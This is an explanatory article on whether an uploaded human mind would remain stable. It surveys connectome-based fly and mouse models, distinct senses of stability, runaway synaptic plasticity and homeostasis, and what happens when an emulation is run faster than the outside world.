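# Would an uploaded human mind stay stable if sped up, connected to software or allowed to edit itself?

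## Brain emulations and what it would mean for one to be stable

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of a particular person's brain in enough detail that the model should think and act as that person. Many writers call it an upload. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and neuroscientists still argue over whether the best existing models of fly and worm brains count as emulations.

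Brain emulation attracts attention partly because a mind running as software could be treated in ways that no biological person can. Its operators could run it faster than the outside world, connect it to other programs, or give it control over its own neurons. Human minds did not evolve under these conditions and sometimes break down under much milder ones, so people worry about whether an emulated mind would stay stable. "Stable" can refer to several different traits, and a person can have some without the others.

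### From a brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and building a model from both. Researchers record activity while the animal is alive, using electrodes or making neurons glow when they are active, to see which cells fire and when. To map the structure after the animal dies, technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces every nerve fibre from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which others and at how many points.

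The next step is to turn the wiring diagram into a running simulation. In the simplest common scheme, each neuron is a single point that adds up its inputs while the total slowly leaks away. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron fires and returns to its resting value. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) used the same settings for all 172,433 cells of a fly model: rest at −52 millivolts, firing at −45, and a pause of 2.2 milliseconds after each spike. Richer schemes divide the neuron into compartments or track its ion channels. The wiring diagram doesn't supply many of the values these schemes need. Where recordings of neural activity exist, modellers usually adjust the unknown values until the model's activity matches the recordings, then test the model on others they held back. They can also attach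 the model to a body, often a virtual one, so that its outputs change what it senses.

Slicing destroys the original brain. The philosopher David Chalmers describes other routes in *Mind Uploading* (2014), an essay on whether an upload would be conscious and the same person as the original. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to individual neurons, learn to imitate them and replace them one by one until no biological tissue remains. Nondestructive uploading would read the brain in the same detail but leave it intact, ideally by scanning it from outside. Chalmers saw no near-term technology that could do such a scan.

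### Imitating behaviour and reproducing its causes

Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at a stated level of detail. They call a model that only has to match the outputs a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which would pick up the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

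A disputed claim about a fruit fly shows how hard it is to tell the two apart from outside. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and released a video of a virtual insect that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian article in Троицкий вариант — Наука on whether a brain can run from its wiring map, Eon had combined a published map, a published neuron model, a model of the fly's visual system and a virtual body. The weak point is the connection between brain and body, because the map ends at the motor neurons and nobody has measured how their firing moves the legs. The engineers built and partly trained that step themselves. By mid-October the company had published no peer-reviewed paper on the result.

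Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington then used a small trained network to connect the wiring of a roundworm's roughly 300 neurons to a virtual fly body. The fly walked convincingly. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to the body the way Eon did it might produce a walking fly. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation* survey, concedes in the same article that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

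Speeding up a mind, connecting it to software and editing its neurons all interfere with the processes that cause its behaviour. There is no reason to expect a model fitted to a person's ordinary behaviour in ordinary conditions to respond to such interference as the person would. Evidence from humans about stress, isolation or brain stimulation applies to an emulation only to the extent that the emulation reproduces the relevant parts of the brain.

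### How far the work has come

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have about ten complete wiring diagrams of it. Models built on these diagrams reproduce some of the worm's behaviour in a virtual body. Yet the doctoral student Davy Deng points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have failed to emulate the worm's brain activity. He concludes that a wiring diagram alone holds too little information.

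Work on the fruit fly has moved fastest. In 2024, a consortium published a map of an adult female's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contact points between neurons. A map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons, followed in September 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* lists the larval zebrafish among the scientists' next goals.

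Minnick and colleagues supply the best evidence so far that such wiring carries information about behaviour. They ran a female fly's wiring in a virtual body, using settings from an earlier model and no training, and it reached 95% of 32 odour sources. When they shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of connections and their signs, the figure fell to 18%. They openly acknowledge that the test is limited because a hand-written rule did the steering, while the network determined whether to approach or avoid.

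A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, and the largest piece densely mapped so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Estimates of what it would take to map the whole brain vary widely. Maximilian Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation* survey, says in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that the Wellcome Trust in 2023 expected it to take up to 17 years, with $7–21 billion for proofreading alone. He now thinks it could be done in five years for $100 million. The McGovern Institute estimates 10 to 15 years. Simulations already cover more of the mouse brain than the maps do. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its makers built it from databases of cell types and connections because nobody has the full wiring of any one mouse.

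The corresponding human sample is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its approximately 16,000 neurons. A later edition of the survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), estimates that a human-scale model would need one to three petabytes of memory and about ten billion billion operations a second. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades. These forecasts are guesses by people who work in the field and hope it succeeds.

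Measuring a brain is probably harder than finding the computing power to emulate it. A wiring map doesn't directly measure how strong each synapse is, and it has no information about how connections change with experience or about neuromodulation, the effect of chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond. Recordings could fill some of these gaps, but nobody has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time, and in people doctors can sample only tiny volumes during treatment. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review in which Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue that measurement limits how faithful a copy can be more than processing does. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a funded project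 with a related aim, which would train a model of the human brain on five years of data not yet collected, and adds that questions about its usefulness and feasibility remain.

The later edition of the survey doesn't require a minimal emulation to have plasticity, the lasting, activity-driven changes in connections that learning and memory depend on. It requires only approximately all the neurons, an accurate map down to the synapse, a variety of cell types, neurons at least as detailed as the single points described above, and timing fine enough for individual spikes. A model could therefore qualify without being able to learn. This omission matters for stability because a copy that does learn needs update rules, which govern how its connections and cell properties change over minutes to years, and errors in those rules could spoil a copy that was perfect on its first day.

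### Three changes to a running mind

The simplest change is speed. The speed factor, k, is the number of seconds that an emulated mind lives through for each second outside, and its subjective time is outside time multiplied by k. Suppose an emulated patent lawyer starts work at nine in the morning with k at 1,000. By five in the afternoon she has lived through 8,000 hours, about eleven months. A colleague outside who takes an hour to answer a question has kept her waiting for six weeks. (Whether hardware could deliver such speeds is another matter.)

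Connecting an emulation to software can mean linking a program directly to its model neurons, not just giving it a screen and a keyboard. For example, engineers could link a translation program to the model neurons that handle the meaning of words in an emulated interpreter. She would then understand foreign sentences as immediately as sentences in her own language. If somebody updated the program, part of what she takes for her own knowledge would change, and she might have no way of feeling the difference.

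Self-modification is a mind's deliberate change of its own neural parameters, as opposed to change through ordinary learning. An emulated proofreader who finds his work dull and can change the settings of his model neurons might strengthen the response to dopamine in circuits that make a task feel worth doing. If this works, the altered man will decide the next day whether to strengthen it further. He could go back to a checkpoint, a saved state from which the emulation can restart, but he would do so only if he wanted to after the alteration.

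### Five things "stable" can mean

An engineer who watches any of these three might call the emulation stable if its neural activity neither dies out nor escalates into something like a seizure. An employer would care more about whether it kept abilities such as perception, reasoning, language and learning. A psychiatrist would look for mental health, including contact with reality, tolerable moods and the ability to run its own life. The emulation's family would want continuity with the original person, so that it remembers their shared past and has developed from it in ways they can understand. Anyone who had trusted the original with money or authority would want its values to stay constant. Gradual change in what a mind wants, called value drift, can occur whether or not the mind stays competent and sane.

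These already occur separately in ordinary life. In the table, "mania" means a sustained state of raised mood or irritability, high energy, fast thought and reduced need for sleep. "Dense amnesia" means an almost complete inability to form new lasting memories. The entries describe typical cases, and individual cases vary.

| Case | Bounded activity | Abilities | Mental health | Continuity | Values |
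|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | yes | largely kept, except judgement | lost | kept | often altered while it lasts |
| Dense amnesia | yes | new learning lost | can be good | kept up to the injury | little changed |
| Religious conversion | yes | kept | good | memories kept, character disputed | changed |
| Ordinary ageing | yes | some decline slowly | usually good | kept from year to year | drift slowly |
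| A single epileptic seizure | lost for minutes | return afterwards | unaffected in the long run | kept | unchanged |

Mania suggests that monitoring an emulation by its output could miss instability. A person in the early stages can talk brilliantly, work through the night and finish tasks they had put off for months. Tests of vocabulary or arithmetic, or a measurement of the average neural firing rate, might show nothing wrong. People in this state often don't recognise that they are ill, so asking them would not help much. Someone who knew how the person usually sleeps, spends money and argues would notice the change first.

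Dense amnesia is almost the reverse. The patient may be calm, courteous and entirely rational within a single conversation, and has the same loyalties as before the injury. He is very stable by the standards of mental health and constant values, but he cannot learn the name of a nurse he meets every day.

Conversion is a harder case because it is unclear whether anything has gone wrong. A banker might find God at fifty, give away most of his savings and come to regard his earlier ambition as a sin, while remaining healthy and good at his job. His old colleagues complain that they have lost him, but he thinks he has finally become himself. No test of health or ability will settle who is right, and observers will tend to judge by what they think of the new values. If an emulation's values changed, people would have the same disagreement, and they would also suspect that the cause was a faulty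 parameter rather than an argument.

Everything about a person changes a little with age, and nobody calls this breakdown, meaning a lasting loss of coherent thought, contact with reality or the ability to function. But small changes add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person keeps 98% of her character and convictions from each year to the next, and that the losses compound. After fifty years she has kept only about 36% (0.98^50), though each year's change seemed trivial.

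Whether that counts as continuity depends on whether one compares each stage with the one before or the last stage with the first. Chalmers leans towards comparing successive stages. If someone's cognitive system changes one component at a time, and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before, he thinks it reasonable to hold that the original person survives, even if the final architecture is wholly different. He is discussing survival, and this would be a very permissive standard of stability, because a long enough series of gentle edits could turn almost anyone into almost anyone else. Philosophers also disagree about what personal identity consists in. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34% favoured a psychological account and 17% a biological one, with many undecided.

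The simulated fly shows a crude version of the same separation. The network's response to an odour is a single number, positive for approach and negative for avoidance. When Minnick and colleagues held that number at zero, the fly reached no odour source, but its leg motor neurons kept firing at 99% of their usual rate. Flies hardly have values in the human sense, but changing this one number removed a goal and left the walking intact, so a test of walking would not have detected the change.

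### Returning to a usual state, or settling into another

Much of this relies on a more technical idea of stability. A state is stable if the system returns to it after a small push, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. How large a push the system can recover from is separate from how quickly it recovers. In a shallow, sticky bowl, the marble may roll back slowly after a small push and leave the bowl after the first hard one. If half of a disturbance fades every ten minutes, a sixty-fourth is left after an hour, so the system will have almost recovered before a second shock of the same size arrives. If the halving takes a day, the effects of hourly shocks will accumulate.

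Many systems have more than one stable state, like a surface with several bowls. A large enough push sends a marble over the rim of one bowl and into the next, where it stays after the push ends. Getting it back takes a push the other way.

Minnick and colleagues found a clear example of a second stable state in their simulated fly. Two groups of neurons in its first centre for smell excite each other in a loop. This loop feeds the Kenyon cells, which the fly needs to remember odours. When the researchers started the network from silence and gave it no input, no Kenyon cell fired. A weak input switched the loop on and activated 67% of the Kenyon cells, which stayed active after the input stopped. In a living fly, 5 to 10% respond to an odour. Weakening one class of synapse to 15% of its nominal strength removed the second stable state. Activity then rose with the input, up to 68% of the cells,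 and fell back to 4% when the input ended.

The switched-on state was stable and its activity was bounded, but it was not normal for a fly. It appears to be an artefact, because the model has no electrical synapses and treats each chemical synapse of the cells concerned as full-strength excitation, an assumption that evidence from living flies does not support. So a copy can have steady states that its original never had, and it may run normally for some time before anything tips it into one. Nobody can say how far this applies to a human brain, since the fly model also lacks neuromodulation and spontaneous activity, which might remove such states or add others.

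The picture of the bowl only partly fits a mind, because people have no single resting point. They sleep, wake, quarrel, concentrate and get bored, and a healthy person returns to a familiar range of conditions in a roughly familiar order. That range also shifts. Someone who recovers from a bereavement sleeps and works again, but is not the same person as the year before. A person can recover from every upset within a week and still be quite different after ten years, so any claim that a mind is stable must specify a period. Some changes also alter the bowl without moving the marble, as the weakened synapses did in the fly. Self-modification is a change of this kind, and after it, past recoveries from ordinary upsets are a poor guide to the next one.

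### Why a mind that never changed would also have failed

One could try to avoid all this by freezing every connection as it was on the day of the scan. The emulation could still think, and could talk for as long as its ongoing activity kept track of the conversation, but it would form no lasting memories, like a person with dense amnesia. People with that condition can be well cared for, but nobody would call such an emulation a successful copy of a mind that used to learn.

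With fixed connections, the simulated flies could not learn, and all 20 kept walking to the odour source whatever had happened to them there. Minnick and colleagues then let one class of synapse weaken under a signal that stood for punishment, and after training none of the 20 reached the source. But plasticity also let a fault in the network's moment-to-moment activity distort what the flies learned. In the network with the stuck loop, flies that received the punishment signal without the odour came to avoid the odour just as thoroughly as flies that received both, because the relevant cells were firing all the time. Once the researchers had weakened the loop, only flies that had received the odour and punishment together learned to avoid the odour.

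Perfectly constant values would be a defect too. People find out that they have been unfair to someone, or that a cause they supported does harm, and the better ones change what they want as a result. A mind that could learn such facts but never revise its wants would be consistent, but it would keep pursuing aims it had good reason to give up. It would also grow less like the original person each year, because she would have kept changing.

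A fairer standard compares an emulation with how much healthy people change over the same amount of subjective time, and considers whether the change came from experience and argument or from a shifted parameter. Running an emulation faster makes this comparison awkward in practice. At a speed factor of 1,000, ten years of subjective life take about three and a half days, so a change in an emulation's opinions between Monday and Friday may simply reflect a decade of thought.

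## Whether the copy would be stable before anything is changed

If engineers scanned a volunteer's brain and ran the copy at ordinary speed in a comfortable virtual body, without altering it, the copy would still contain errors, because no scan or model is perfect. Whether it was still sane after a month would depend largely on whether brains can tolerate such errors.

### What brains can absorb

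The economist Robin Hanson made the optimistic case in a 1994 essay for the futurist magazine Extropy. He imagined dividing the brain into small units, such as cells or synapses, and modelling how each unit's state changes as it interacts with others. Because ordinary physics and chemistry are local and finite, and brain states are stable against small disturbances, he concluded that each unit should have a model good enough for the whole simulated brain to behave like the original, though it might be hard to find.

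Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, quotes a fuller version of the argument from Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*. Hanson argues that evolution shaped the brain to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be fairly isolated from the cell's other processes. He points to artificial ears and eyes, which work without copying the original tissue in full. But a cochlear implant works because a living brain learns, over months, to interpret its crude signals, and an emulation would have to reproduce that ability to learn.

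Cases of brain damage also seem to suggest that minds are robust. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere of the brain in a child with severe epilepsy, and many of these children grow up able to walk, talk and reason. But the location of the damage matters a great deal. A commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online dialogue about a plan to upload people before 2040, notes that losing 1% of one's neurons is enough to destroy the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. People can lose far more without noticing if the loss is scattered.

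Unlike a wound or scattered cell death, an error in modelling one receptor affects every cell that carries it. People also recover from brain injuries largely through plasticity, so their recovery is evidence about brains whose update rules are correct, and tells us much less about a copy whose update rules are wrong.

### What one kind of molecule can do

In anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, which the neurologist Josep Dalmau and colleagues described in 2007, the immune system makes antibodies against a single type of receptor. NMDA receptors help neurons respond to the transmitter glutamate and make lasting changes at synapses. The antibodies make neurons pull these receptors in from their surfaces. Within days or weeks, a previously healthy person may become paranoid, hallucinate and stop forming memories, and many patients later have seizures or lose consciousness. Most improve substantially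 after doctors suppress the immune attack, although recovery can take many months.

Most of the patient's neurons and connections survive the illness. A wiring diagram made at its height would probably look much like one made before it, even though the person was psychotic when the later one was made. An emulation built from the right diagram but with far too few working NMDA receptors could be in a similar condition from the start.

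Common drugs have milder effects. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, can stop someone from remembering an evening when they talked normally. Antidepressants such as fluoxetine change how people process emotion, and their effect on mood usually takes weeks to develop. These drugs also leave the brain's wiring in place.

This shows that an error can involve a tiny share of the brain's molecules and still have a very large effect. It doesn't refute Hanson's premise, because losing most of one receptor type is not a small perturbation. Hanson expected many failures before the first success, and in the same Extropy essay he predicts that most models that are not quite good enough, such as those that get the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong, would go mad or attempt suicide. His argument supports the claim that a stable copy can exist, but it gives little reason to expect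 the first copies to be stable.

### From milliseconds to days

Researchers understand the fastest processes best. The equations for how a neuron fires over a few milliseconds have matched recordings for decades. Over slightly longer periods, recent use temporarily strengthens or weakens a synapse. *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales* (Zenke and Gerstner, 2017) gives the example of four spikes in quick succession, whose effect on a synapse fades within a few hundred milliseconds. Such brief changes probably adjust how strongly a neuron responds rather than store memories.

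Lasting plasticity can begin within seconds. Its effects persist for hours or longer, and further processes consolidate them after about an hour. Over days, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. These slower changes depend on gene activity, newly made proteins, hormones and sleep. They are hard to observe because electron microscopy works only on dead tissue, so it can't show the same synapse before and after a day's learning.

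The researcher known as davidad, whose plan the *moonshot* dialogue discusses, describes a standard argument for leaving out most of the slow chemistry. People react in a fraction of a second, so individual neurons must respond even faster. In that time, molecules can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. The rest of the response must be electrical, so it must happen at cell membranes. Davidad adds that these membranes contain at least dozens of proteins whose differences matter, which a scan would also have to measure.

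This argument works well for reactions but poorly for a week of living. Commenters on the dialogue objected that most of the thinking people care about takes longer than five minutes. One cited a worm neuron that stores a learned temperature by adjusting its internal signalling, a change that takes several hours and requires new proteins.

Byrnes gives a similar example from mammals. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food, but it forms no aversion if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Two molecular processes in the insular cortex seem to explain this. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after the new taste, and one winds down after about three hours, the other after about eight. A researcher who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would struggle to make sense of the data. An emulation built on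 that assumption might converse normally but still learn the wrong things from experience.

### A copy that cannot learn

Modellers could avoid the slow processes by keeping the strengths of the connections fixed, but the copy would then have severe amnesia. On the standard view, a lasting memory consists mainly of changes in the strengths of particular synapses, so the copy could form few if any new lasting memories.

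The usual comparison is with Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. during his lifetime. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could reason, converse and recall much of his earlier life, but he could form hardly any new memories of facts or events. Yet when the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, he improved over several days without ever remembering that he had practised.

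A copy with fixed connections would be worse off than H.M., because it could not learn even that skill. H.M.'s brain also kept regulating its own activity until he died in 2008, whereas no slow process would correct the copy's neurons if they started out firing slightly too much. The simulated fly's smell circuit got stuck in this kind of network. On the other hand, learning can't cause runaway changes in fixed connections, and the copy's values would have little chance to drift.

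People disagree about how useful such a person would be. Davidad, commenting on the *moonshot* dialogue, says uploads made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Another participant imagines copying a mathematics olympiad medallist just before an exam, and suspects the copy would still do well. The reply was that the medallist did most of the relevant learning in the preceding months. A frozen physicist might know a great deal of string theory and still be unable to develop a new idea over several weeks.

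### Why learning can run away

A copy that does learn faces a different danger. Many synapses follow a rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed: if one neuron helps make another fire, the connection between them gets stronger. The stronger connection makes the second neuron fire more, which strengthens the connection again.

Suppose neuron A fires steadily at 10 spikes a second, and neuron B fires at 10 × w, where w is the strength of the connection from A. In the original brain w was 0.5, so B fired at 5 spikes a second. The scan wrongly recorded w as 0.25, so B starts at 2.5 spikes a second in the copy. If the learning rule adds 0.001 × (A's rate) × (B's rate) to w every minute, it adds 0.001 × 10 × 10w, or 0.1w, so the connection grows by 10% a minute.

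B's firing rate climbs back to its proper level in the eighth minute, but nothing in the rule stops it from rising further. After an hour, the equations predict that B fires 761 times a second, far faster than most neurons could sustain. Many learning rules also weaken a connection when B is not very active, which makes B even less active and weakens the connection further, until B falls silent.

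The rule needs a restraint. Let b be a running average of B's rate, and let the restraint remove 0.1w × (b/5)² each minute. The total change is then

Δw = 0.1w × (1 − (b/5)²)

Growth and restraint cancel at an average of 5 spikes a second. This formula simplifies Oja's rule, a classic formula that Zenke and Gerstner use to make the same point. The result depends heavily on how quickly b follows B's actual rate.

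| Minutes | B's rate with no restraint | With an immediate restraint | With a restraint averaging over a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 17 | 4.9 | 11 |
| 30 | 44 | 5.0 | 21 |
| 60 | 761 | 5.0 | about 130 |

The immediate restraint repairs the scanning error and then holds B steady. The slow restraint has the same target, but after an hour its average still includes too much of the quiet period, so B's firing rate climbs to a peak of about 165 spikes a second after about 70 minutes. The average then overshoots the target and stays high for hours, which nearly silences B for most of the day.

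Living neurons do have a slow process that counteracts changes in their activity. The review *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* describes experiments in which Gina Turrigiano and colleagues used a toxin to block the activity of cultured neurons. Over hours and days, the neurons strengthened their synapses. When the researchers blocked inhibition, which made the neurons fire too much, the synapses weakened. This process, called synaptic scaling, multiplies the strengths of all a cell's synapses by the same factor. That preserves their relative strengths, which probably matter for memory. But according to another review, *Models of Metaplasticity*, scaling takes about a day in culture and two to three days in living visual cortex.

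That seems to be much too slow. Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner (2013), in *Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector*, simulated 25,000 randomly connected neurons with a learning rule that matches recordings from visual cortex. The network stayed stable for 24 simulated hours only if the restraint responded within seconds to minutes. When the restraint was slower than a sharp limit, activity exploded in less than an hour, and when it was very fast, the network tended to fall silent. Zenke and Gerstner think that any published value for this limit could be wrong by a factor of five or ten, but probably not by a hundred. A day is 1,440 minutes, so even if the limit were ten times longer, a restraint that takes a day would be unlikely to meet it.

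Faster synaptic scaling would cause other problems. Zenke and Gerstner calculate that if a restraint always pulls a neuron's activity back to one target within two seconds, the neuron can signal a stimulus that lasts half a second but will suppress one that lasts more than five. In some models, a fast restraint also erases what the synapses have learned. Zenke and Gerstner suggest instead that several fast processes keep activity within a range but let it vary freely there. *Diverse synaptic plasticity mechanisms orchestrated to form and retrieve memories* reports a model network of this type that could store and recall memories. Removing any one of its mechanisms impaired the network, and one of them, which stops synapses from weakening too far, was hypothetical.

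Another possibility is that neurons learn only at selected moments, in which case a slower restraint might be enough. *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma* points out that models needing a fast restraint typically assume that plasticity is always on, whereas the brain regulates it closely. Bellotti, Aljaberi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Neuronal morphology imposes a tradeoff between stability, accuracy and efficiency* that scaling across a whole neuron is bound to be slow, and can itself cause instability unless the cell gives up some speed or accuracy.

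Healthy people learn all day without their neural activity growing out of control, so living brains clearly have some way to prevent it. Nobody knows which combination of processes does this. If engineers copied only the well-measured ones, the emulated network might fail on its first day, and they would notice. It would be worse if they added a stabilizing mechanism of their own, adjusted it until the activity looked healthy, and didn't notice that it was slowly erasing what the person knew.

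### If the rules are only slightly wrong

Most errors would probably be milder than a runaway. Drugs that act on plasticity and mood seldom make people incoherent, and a copy with slightly wrong update rules might resemble someone who has taken such a drug for years. The copy's family would recognise her, but she might learn more slowly, recover less well from disappointments or gradually become colder.

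But the comparison may be too reassuring. A patient's brain partly adapts to a drug, and the patient can usually stop taking it. The copy's error would be in the mechanisms that do the adapting, and it would act every day. If a faulty rule made certain connections 0.1% too strong each day, and nothing restrained them, they would be 44% too strong after a year. A working restraint would prevent this unless its target were also wrong, in which case it would hold the connections at the wrong strength.

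Wrong rules could also put an emulation into states that no biological brain can enter. A living neuron must pause after each spike and can run short of transmitter, and overexcitation can kill it. A simulated neuron has only the limits its makers included. Psychiatry would be of limited help, because no patient would ever have been in such a state.

### Whether engineers must understand what they copy

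Byrnes contrasts two ways of building an emulation. Engineers could measure how each type of neuron responds, build models from those measurements, connect them according to a brain map and run the result without understanding how it works. Alternatively, they could first work out which learning procedures the brain's circuits carry out, write those procedures as readable software and load it with one person's memories and habits from a scan. He is pessimistic about the first method and thinks the second is more promising.

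One of his examples is the release of milk during breastfeeding. Every few minutes, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. That behaviour is easy to describe, but the physiologist Gareth Leng and others spent decades explaining how the individual cells produce it. In their 2008 model, the cells release oxytocin and other signals from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks treat as inputs. The researchers knew throughout what behaviour they were trying to reproduce. Engineers on the first route would not know this for most circuits in an emulation, so they couldn't tell whether a missing pulse was a fault.

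Byrnes suspects that there are about as many odd components as circuits. Some receptors, for example, set off chains of reactions that can change almost anything about a cell, including its plasticity rules, over almost any period. Characterising the neurons would be less work if a few kinds explained a great variety of circuits, as believers in the first route may hope.

In reply, a commenter who had joined a workshop group on "Lo-Fi Uploading" agreed that modelling every detail was too complex, and proposed skipping most of the neuroscience. Researchers would record a mouse's behaviour in an environment full of sensors and train an artificial network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. They would then train a second network to predict the first one's settings from a brain scan. This may well be the easier way to get convincing behaviour, but it has the same weakness as a model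 trained on a diary, because a few weeks of recordings contain little information about how an individual changes over ten years.

Another commenter also doubted the readable version, since any simplified account of a circuit might omit something subtle, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that a high-level copy was accurate. Byrnes responds to this sort of worry in his post by arguing that someone who knows what a process is for can estimate what is lost by leaving it out. This would help with stability, because an engineer who knew how the brain restrains its own learning would know what to look for when the restraint failed, but it would not guarantee that the account was complete.

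Byrnes also cautions against reading too much into the failure to emulate the roundworm. When a commenter took the failure to mean that human uploads are far off, Byrnes replied that davidad had worked on emulating the worm and was still hopeful about emulating people.

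## Running a mind faster than the world around it

Suppose engineers have solved these problems and the copy is stable at ordinary speed. If they then run it a thousand times faster, and everything that affects the mind speeds up together, the mind can't tell the difference. It would not be strained like an engine running far above its design speed, which overheats and wears out because its metal and the air around it stay the same.

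### Why speed by itself changes nothing

Let x be the full state of an emulated brain, its body and its surroundings, including every voltage and every synaptic strength. Let u(t) be whatever reaches this system from outside at time t, such as a voice through a microphone. The system's rate of change depends on its state and its input:

dx/dt = F(x, u(t))

Now play the same history k times faster, so that the state at time t is y(t) = x(kt). By the chain rule,

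dy/dt = kF(y, u(kt))

A perfect speed-up therefore needs every internal process to run k times faster and every outside input to arrive k times faster. In subjective time, s = kt, the equation becomes dy/ds = F(y, u(s)), which no longer contains k. The emulation has the same thoughts in the same order, and each one seems to take as long as before. Brains are noisy, so two runs would differ in detail even at the same speed, but the speed-up would not change the range of likely histories.

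A digital emulation speeds up almost automatically on a faster computer, because it advances in steps that each represent perhaps a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and a faster computer completes more steps per second. Analogue hardware needs more care. The BrainScaleS chips at Heidelberg University imitate neurons with electrical circuits that run about a thousand times faster than living cells, so their designers have to shorten every delay and decay time by the same factor. Random noise in the equations has to grow by only the square root of the speed factor. At a speed factor of 1,000, multiplying the noise by 1,000 would make the neurons about 32 times too noisy.

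Speed can harm an uploaded mind only indirectly. Part of the system may fail to speed up, engineers may simplify the model to reach the speed they want, or the mind may live through a great deal of time.

### Parts that keep their old pace

The neglected part could be inside the emulation. For example, its makers might add a routine that corrects each neuron's average activity once a minute by the computer's clock. At a speed factor of 1,000, the corrections would come about 17 subjective hours apart. In the earlier example of neurons A and B, a restraint not much slower than this failed to keep B steady. If virtual daylight were tied to the same clock, each twelve-hour day would seem to last 16 months.

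Mistakes like these are easy to fix once somebody notices them. The outside world is a bigger problem because nobody can speed it up.

| Event outside | k = 5 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot arm responds in 0.01 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| A cup falls one metre | 2.3 seconds | 7.5 minutes | 5 days |
| Someone replies after one second | 5 seconds | 17 minutes | 12 days |
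| A day passes | 5 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* compares a fast emulation to people locked in a room where a year passes for each day outside. Even with an internet connection, they would wait over six minutes for a page that loads in one second outside. But the essay notes that an emulation, unlike these prisoners, can work on something else while it waits or slow down to ordinary speed for a conversation. How badly the waiting affects it would depend partly on whether it controls its own speed and partly on whether it has company at that speed, since solitude has its own effects.

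Fast emulations would have trouble talking even to each other if they were far apart. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel that far and back, which they would experience as a tenth of a second.

A sped-up mind with a physical body would also have to adapt to gravity that seems weaker. Hanson gives emulations that run a thousand times faster than human minds bodies about a millimetre tall, because small limbs can swing back and forth much faster than large ones and so keep up with the brain. To a creature a thousand times smaller that lives a thousand times faster, gravity seems a thousand times weaker. A cup that slips from its hand, one millimetre above the floor, takes about 14 subjective seconds to land.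 The emulation would have to relearn how to walk, pour and catch, though astronauts also learn to move in weak gravity and stay sane.

### When actions have late effects

People are sensitive to delays between what they do and what they sense. In 1950 Bernard Lee reported that speakers who heard their own voices slightly late through headphones began to stammer, repeat syllables and slow down. In later experiments, delays of about 200 milliseconds, roughly the length of a syllable, disrupted speech the most, and much longer delays disrupted it less.

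Delay can also make a person's own actions feel like someone else's. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert (1999) had people move a lever with one hand while a robot copied the movement and stroked their other palm with foam. When the foam moved immediately, people found it less ticklish than when the robot moved by itself. As the researchers added delays of up to a few tenths of a second, the touch became more ticklish. The usual explanation is that the brain predicts what its own movements will feel like and weakens the matching sensation. A late sensation doesn't match the prediction, so the brain treats it more like an outside event.

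The brain can adjust to a constant lag. Chess Stetson and colleagues (2006) had people press a key that triggered a flash about a tenth of a second later. After many trials, their brains partly discounted the delay. When a flash then came sooner than expected, people often thought it had come before they pressed the key.

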